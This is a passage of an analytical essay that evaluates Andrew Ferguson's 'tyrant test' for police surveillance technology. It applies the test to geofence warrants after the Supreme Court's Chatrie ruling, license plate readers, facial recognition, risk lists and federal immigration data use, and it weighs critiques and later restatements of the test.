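The Supreme Court decided a similar case, *United States v. Chatrie*, in June 2026. After a robbery at a Virginia credit union, police had used a warrant to make Google hand over location data for phones within 150 meters. According to UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026), the justices ruled 6–3 that this was a search but left a lower court to decide whether such a warrant was valid. Much of the scheme depends on a judge's signature, and Ferguson told The Record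 that the judge who signed this warrant had just finished his training and had never been to law school.

A legislature could settle the question by requiring police to name the car. The Gazette reports that an Iowa bill would require a warrant for a specific plate or vehicle to view images more than 24 hours old, and would require a city or county to pass an ordinance before using plate readers at all. Of the recent proposals, this is probably the closest to Ferguson's, but a day of warrantless access is long enough to see who went to a protest. A bill from the Arizona Legislature would generally require a warrant or a subpoena after 48 hours, and a city attorney could issue the subpoena. That would fail Ferguson's judicial check, because the executive branch could approve its own search. Flock's plan to make officers attach a case code to every search would also fail, because the officer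 supplies the code.

Ferguson writes about searching stored plates, but plate readers can also check passing cars against a list and alert the police immediately. The ACLU's *Local Automatic License Plate Reader Privacy Model Bill* (2026) would allow such matches for missing people, the cars of people wanted on felony warrants, and uninsured cars. Ferguson's text implies that every use needs a warrant based on probable cause of a crime. That would rule out most alerts for uninsured cars, and some for missing people unless the law had an exception for emergencies. His facial recognition article suggests separate rules for public safety emergencies, and a plate reader law would need something similar.

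The city would also have to decide how to handle searches by police from elsewhere. LAist mentions a Texas officer who searched a national plate database for a woman who had had an abortion. A local warrant rule wouldn't prevent such a search if outside police can search the city's data directly, and the ACLU's *Automatic License Plate Reader Privacy Model Bill* (2026) would forbid agencies to give them that access. But Ferguson warns that even a warrant offers little protection in a state that has made abortion a crime.

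Ferguson uses "systemic check" to mean that the checks overlap, which matters most when one of them fails. Suppose the police chief wants to follow the mayor's loudest critic and finds a compliant judge. The application still leaves a written record, the critic can sue, and the council or the neighborhood's jury can withdraw its permission.

### A list of people

Ferguson never applies these checks to a list that scores individuals by risk, so any verdict on one is an inference from his rules. A list like Chicago's, which scored almost everyone the police arrested, would probably fail. The racial audit alone could rule it out, given how many of the city's young Black men had a score. People could sue only if they knew they were on the list, so the law would have to require the police to tell them, which Ferguson doesn't mention. It is also unclear what a neighborhood jury would vote on, unless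 it could keep its own residents off the list.

The judicial check is a bigger obstacle. Probable cause has to concern a crime, and a risk score is a forecast, so no judge could approve a visit to a man's home merely because he ranked high. A detective investigating a shooting might ask for a suspect's score, but the score wouldn't help show who fired the gun. If the rule were applied strictly, the police could hardly ever use the list.

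But the same reasoning would rule out PredPol's maps, and even an analyst's study of burglary reports, which Ferguson defended against people who wanted to ban it. He names predictive policing among the technologies that a legislature might authorize, but he also writes that police would need at least probable cause to use "any technology", and no forecast can meet that standard. He may mean only tools for investigating a particular crime, as his next sentence suggests. If so, predictive systems, whose failures he uses to argue for the test, would not face the judicial check. Only the council, the neighborhood juries and the racial audit could then block a risk list, and one with better data than Chicago's might pass.

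### What no warrant could authorize

The test is much clearer about facial recognition. With a warrant, police could compare a picture of the robber from the bank's camera with their mugshots. They couldn't connect the software to the city's street cameras and identify everyone who walked by, because a judge can't find probable cause against a crowd. In his article on facial recognition, Ferguson calls for an explicit ban on this kind of scanning in ordinary police work, on both live and stored video. One of his reasons is that people might stay away from a protest or a religious service if they thought a camera could identify them.

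That article would also stop officers from using the software to confirm a driver's identity at a traffic stop. Ferguson worries that they would claim to be checking a license in order to identify someone without a warrant. He would allow such checks only at international borders, where travelers already show passports.

Open-ended searches of location data would be illegal for the same reason that scanning a crowd would be, no matter how carefully a department had written its policies. Police could not obtain the private papers and home data that Ferguson wants to put off limits, even with a named suspect and a super warrant.

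## Would the checks hold against an actual tyrant?

All of these rules work only if people are willing to enforce them. Ferguson wants a system that would "limit even the worst actor", but at the end of the 2021 article he concedes that the test is "not a cure" and that it relies on individuals to use the tools it gives them.

Ferguson expects people who want to ban police surveillance to say that he has only made the technocratic approach stricter, and he admits that almost all their criticisms of that approach apply to his own. He expects people who trust the police to say that the test is onerous enough to hold back innovation. "This claim is accurate," he writes. Departments would face lawsuits and extra reporting, involving ordinary residents would make complex decisions slower and less consistent, and opponents would use the oversight rules to try to stop technologies they disliked.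 Ferguson accepts these drawbacks for the sake of avoiding tyranny. He also grants that a framework borrowed from the Constitution may not free people from inequalities that the Constitution helped to create.

His list leaves out an obvious problem, which is that a tyrant could repeal the rules or ignore them.

### A ruler who changes the rules

No published critic seems to have raised this objection, but it follows from Ferguson's choice to restrict searches rather than collection. Suppose a city keeps a year of license plate records and requires a warrant to search them. A new mayor wins a friendly majority on the council, which repeals the requirement. The police can now look up trips that people made while the law still protected them.

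Ferguson could reply that the tyrant would have to defeat several institutions at once, because the neighborhood juries could withdraw their approval and residents could sue. That reply is persuasive if the tyrant is a mayor who controls only the police, but weak if the mayor also controls the council, which could repeal all the checks together. A mayor could not repeal the checks if they were in state law, but a governor with a friendly legislature could.

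Deleting the data, or never storing it centrally, protects people better. In July 2025 Google moved Location History, a running record of where its users' phones have been, from its servers to the users' devices. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), Google says it can therefore no longer use this data to answer geofence warrants, which demand information on every phone near a crime. A new government would have no central archive of this data to search. But Google made the change voluntarily and could reverse it. Ferguson's checks also set no deadline for deleting what the police collect.

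A tyrant might not need to repeal any of the checks, because a warrant can cover whatever the government has made a crime. In a 2026 interview on the physicist Sean Carroll's podcast Mindscape, Ferguson imagined a government that treats protests against ICE, the federal immigration enforcement agency, as the crime of disrupting federal officers. Investigators could then get the protesters' data with an ordinary warrant. The test's super warrant would hold up better, because it is available only for serious violent felonies and so wouldn't cover a peaceful protest. So would the ban on searching private papers, which applies whatever the crime.

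The checks should also work better against what Ferguson, speaking to Back in America, called the "petty tyrant of your sheriff". GBH's *New Bedford City Council wants Flock cameras taken down* (2026) cites a Washington Post report that authorities around the country had accused at least 50 officers of using plate readers for unauthorized purposes. A warrant rule would make such searches plainly illegal, and a right to sue would give the victims a remedy. However, the figure of 50 includes only officers who were caught.

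### Does approval make surveillance harder to remove?

An abolitionist objection to the CCOPS laws also applies to the tyrant test. In *Police Surveillance Can't Be Reformed. It Must Be Abolished*, Khan and White argue that these laws treat abusive surveillance as acceptable so long as the police follow a procedure. They point to Los Angeles, where the police department adopted a facial recognition system even though more than 98 percent of public commenters rejected it.

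Ferguson has a good answer to that example, because his surveillance juries could have refused the system. He would find it harder to answer another of Khan and White's arguments, that majority approval doesn't make oppression just. They note that a large majority of white Americans approved of segregation. A neighborhood jury could likewise approve cameras that the police then used mainly against a few residents. The equal protection check would help if those residents were Black, but it would do much less for people sleeping on the street.

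Southerland (2023) gives a more sympathetic reply in *The Master's Tools and a Mission*. He accepts that oversight laws can legitimize surveillance but still thinks abolitionists should use them, because they reveal information when the police comply and offer ways to limit or stop a technology. Yet he also finds little evidence that oversight laws, apart from outright bans, have been central to stopping a technology. This should worry Ferguson, who builds on the same laws. In Ferguson's defense, the community bodies Southerland studied mostly advise city councils, while a surveillance jury would have a veto.

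### Lost evidence and too much paperwork

One of Ferguson's own examples shows what evidence the police might lose. He told Back in America about a Boston man whose wife had disappeared and whose Google searches included "Ten ways to dispose of a dead body". Ferguson called the searches "the best evidence one could imagine". If a legislature extended his proposed ban on searching home data to cover search histories, prosecutors couldn't use that evidence.

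In *Chatrie*, officers learned from witnesses and video that a bank robber seemed to be talking on a phone, but they could find out nothing more. Almost a month later they asked for a geofence warrant, which led them to a suspect. A rule requiring an individual target would have blocked the search. It is hard to say how many other cases the police would lose. The Supreme Court noted some uncertainty about how often geofence searches work, even though the number of geofence warrants Google received rose from 982 in 2018 to more than 11,000 in 2020.

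Ferguson has more recently replied that police could still get most data if they met a standard like the one for wiretaps. He told Carroll that investigators save wiretaps for their most important cases because they must show that nothing else will work. Such a standard would hinder the police less, but it would also give up the absolute protection he proposed in 2021 for private papers.

The paperwork is another problem. Ferguson keeps all the reports and audits of the technocratic approach and adds juries, warrants and lawsuits, but he doesn't ask how nearly 18,000 law enforcement agencies would manage all of it. Only a handful of places have community oversight bodies, and Southerland lists a lack of power and capacity among their problems.

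The best reply is that an agency that can't afford the oversight shouldn't have the technology, and that refusing it takes few resources. Bandera, Texas, has about 900 people and had a state grant for eight Flock cameras. Its council didn't need a privacy officer or an impact report to end the contract. It did so by a 3–2 vote, as 404 Media's *After Town Bans Flock, Councilmember Crashes Out, Proposes Internet and Phone Ban* reports.

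But this only works if the law makes "no" the default. New Bedford, Massachusetts, had cameras before it had rules for them. In August 2026 the council asked for the cameras to be covered or taken down until it could pass legislation, and GBH reported that this might not happen.

Even a well-organized city can miss the combined effect of its surveillance tools if it judges them one at a time. The Berkeley Police Accountability Board's *Flock Safety* (2026), a letter to the city council, objects that three separate proposals relied on Flock. Together with the city's existing plate readers, they would have put the police department's entire active surveillance system in the hands of one company. Ferguson's juries would vote on each technology as it came up, so they could approve every piece of a system that they would have rejected as a whole.

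### Federal agencies and private data

A neighborhood jury has no power over a federal agency, and usually none over the county. St. Paul, Minnesota, has been pulling back from plate readers and police drones, but Combs (2026), in *Overview*, reports that activists and council members there still worry about cameras run by the county. The best evidence for this objection is recent federal immigration enforcement, though no published critic of the test seems to have raised it.

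In January 2026 the Department of Homeland Security, which includes ICE, published an inventory of its uses of AI. Hendrix (2026), in *How to Apply the 'Tyrant Test' to Technology*, counts more than 200 uses, almost 40 percent more than in July 2025. ICE had added 24, including tools that process tips, review social media and phone data, and confirm people's identities with facial recognition. At least 23 of the department's uses involved facial recognition or another biometric method.

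The department met one part of the executive check by telling the public what it had. But publishing an inventory doesn't require Congress to approve a tool or a judge to approve a search, and it gives no local body a vote. Ferguson would also forbid the use of facial recognition to confirm identities, except at the border. The inventory's total is weak evidence of abuse, though, because it includes projects still in development and counts a tool for sorting tips the same as one for scanning faces.

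ICE also uses software from Palantir, a company that links separate databases so that investigators can search them together. Ferguson told the podcast Back in America that the software lets the agency use information people gave the government when they applied for asylum or immigration status. The host added that another Palantir tool uses Medicaid records to map where people live and gives each address a confidence score. The missing check is a restriction on use. Ferguson says no law stops the government from taking data people provided for one purpose and using it for another. A rule on collection wouldn't have helped, because the government had good reasons to collect asylum applications and medical records. This is the best argument for his decision to regulate searches, even though it leaves archives that a tyrant could inherit.

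License plate data shows how an agency can bypass an existing check. According to the ACLU of South Dakota, many communities recoiled when they learned that Flock was sharing their plate data with ICE for deportations. A council that had approved cameras for its own police had no say over how ICE used the data. A warrant rule that bound ICE might have blocked many of these searches, because Ferguson's version requires evidence of a crime and being in the country unlawfully is usually a civil matter. More than 55 localities ended their Flock contracts within a year, so the legislative check did stop new collection, but only after federal agents had already seen some of the data.

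Agencies can also avoid going to a judge by buying data. Ferguson says ICE buys location data from private companies to track people. He told The Record that the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, a bill to end such purchases, hadn't become law.

Ferguson could reply that the test isn't limited to cities. Congress could impose the same checks on federal agencies, but when Carroll asked about the chances of reform, Ferguson said that "getting anything through Congress is difficult". Until Congress acts, a city's best protection against federal misuse is to collect less data or refuse to share it.

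These examples do support the test's premise. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) argues that AI can enable authoritarian practices in any kind of state, partly because it greatly reduces the cost and labor of mass surveillance. An elected government can therefore unintentionally build much of what a tyrant would need.

### What *Chatrie* means for relying on judges

Before the Supreme Court decided *Chatrie*, Ferguson told The Record that the justices would take a "half measure" and require a warrant. He was roughly right, since they ruled that obtaining even two hours of someone's location data is a search.

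The reasoning extends beyond Location History. The government had argued that people give up their privacy when they share data with a company, under what is known as the third-party doctrine. The Supreme Court refused to apply the doctrine, and compared location records to emails, photographs and calendars, which people regard as their own even when Google stores them. Daniel Solove, a privacy scholar and colleague of Ferguson's, writes on his blog TeachPrivacy (2026) that the doctrine may soon apply to very little. That would strengthen the judicial check without new legislation. But the police in *Chatrie* had demanded the data, so the case didn't settle whether an agency may buy it instead.

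The ruling is less encouraging about remedies. The trial judge had found that the warrant "plainly violates" the Fourth Amendment but let prosecutors use the evidence, under an exception for officers who rely on a warrant in good faith. As the Federalist Society explains, Justice Alito argued in dissent that this exception would keep the evidence admissible no matter what the Court decided. So Okello Chatrie, the man the police identified, could win the constitutional argument and still get no remedy. This is a good reason for Ferguson's separate right to sue.

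The ruling also came seven years after the robbery, and a tyrant could do a lot of damage in that time. By the time of the ruling, Google had already changed its storage, so police could no longer obtain Location History from it in this way.

The lower court still has to decide how specific such a warrant must be. Under this one, Google first supplied anonymous data on every phone in the area during the hour around the robbery. Officers then picked some of those phones and got two hours of their movements, including outside the area. Finally, they asked for names. According to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOTUS holds that cell phone user has reasonable expectation of privacy* (2026), Justice Jackson thought the later stages weren't specific enough. If other judges agree, police will have to return to a judge or set out in advance how they will narrow the list, which would bring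 the law closer to Ferguson's scheme.

But a stricter rule won't help much if judges barely read the applications. TeachPrivacy cites a study in which judges eventually approved 98 percent of the warrants they reviewed, with a median review time of three minutes. Some of those applications were presumably sound, since officers have an incentive not to submit hopeless ones. Still, three minutes is little time to understand a three-stage search of Google's records. In Issues in Science and Technology's *Incriminating Ourselves*, a 2026 review of Ferguson's new book, J. B. Branch says that safeguards such as warrants depend on the judges and lawyers who apply them, and that Ferguson should have said more about training judges to understand the technology.

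### How Ferguson has restated the test

That book, *Your Data Will Be Used Against You*, has a chapter on the tyrant test. Ferguson summarized the idea for Back in America as "assume the worst". He said people should imagine a tyrant reading their most embarrassing Google search and design protections against that. He gave the same advice in the 2021 article, and his remedies are still laws, courts, local bodies and individual rights.

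The biggest change is that Ferguson now applies the test to data that people create about themselves with phones, cars, doorbells and even pacemakers. In 2021 he was mainly concerned with technology that police departments buy and use. The change widens the group at risk. He told Back in America that police technology mainly targets poor people and communities of color, but a senator's search history is as exposed as anyone's. He hopes this will make reform bipartisan. It may, but a senator who wants to protect his own searches has no particular reason to care about cameras in a poor neighborhood.

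Ferguson has also become less tentative about the tyrant, whom he called "metaphorical" in 2021. He now says the test was "more of a thought experiment" when he wrote it, and describes ICE's use of technology as a clear move toward authoritarian surveillance. He also says that America "was founded on the Tyrant test", although in the article he insisted that the test was different from the Fourth Amendment.

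The consequences of failing the test have also become harsher. In Ferguson's *Your Data Will Be Used Against You*, technology that fails "should not be sold or used". Banning sales extends the test to companies and their customers, whereas the checks in the 2021 article mostly controlled the police. Ferguson also writes in the book that surveillance data needn't be kept, or be accessible to anyone but the user. Not keeping the data, or giving only the user access, would protect people from a tyrant who inherits an archive much better than a warrant rule would.

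But he doesn't apply it consistently. He told Carroll that he wrote about limits on police and prosecutors instead of a general data protection law because Congress had failed to pass one. Under such limits, Amazon could keep its recordings as long as the police couldn't easily get them, and a tyrant could remove the limits.

The 2021 test is whether other people have the power to stop a tyrant. The shorter wording also makes the test easier to misunderstand. Carroll described the chapter's question as whether a technology could help a hypothetical tyrant. Almost any technology that records people could, so nearly everything would fail on that reading.

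### Has anyone adopted it?

There is little sign that anyone has used the tyrant test. No court or legislature appears to have used it by name. Some recent license plate reader laws share features with it, but nothing suggests that their drafters took those features from Ferguson.

Scholarly criticism of the test by name is just as hard to find. The Regulatory Review's *The "Tyrant Test" for New Surveillance Technologies* (2022) summarizes the article without criticizing it. A piece in *Insights and Impact*, published by Ferguson's then employer, American University, presents the test as common ground for starting a conversation, much as Ferguson did. Hendrix put the name in the title of a podcast episode, but Solove's post on *Chatrie* and Branch's review discuss the 2026 book without mentioning the test. Abolitionists and privacy scholars have indirectly challenged many of the test's components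 by criticizing oversight laws and warrants, but hardly anyone has examined the surveillance jury, its most original part.
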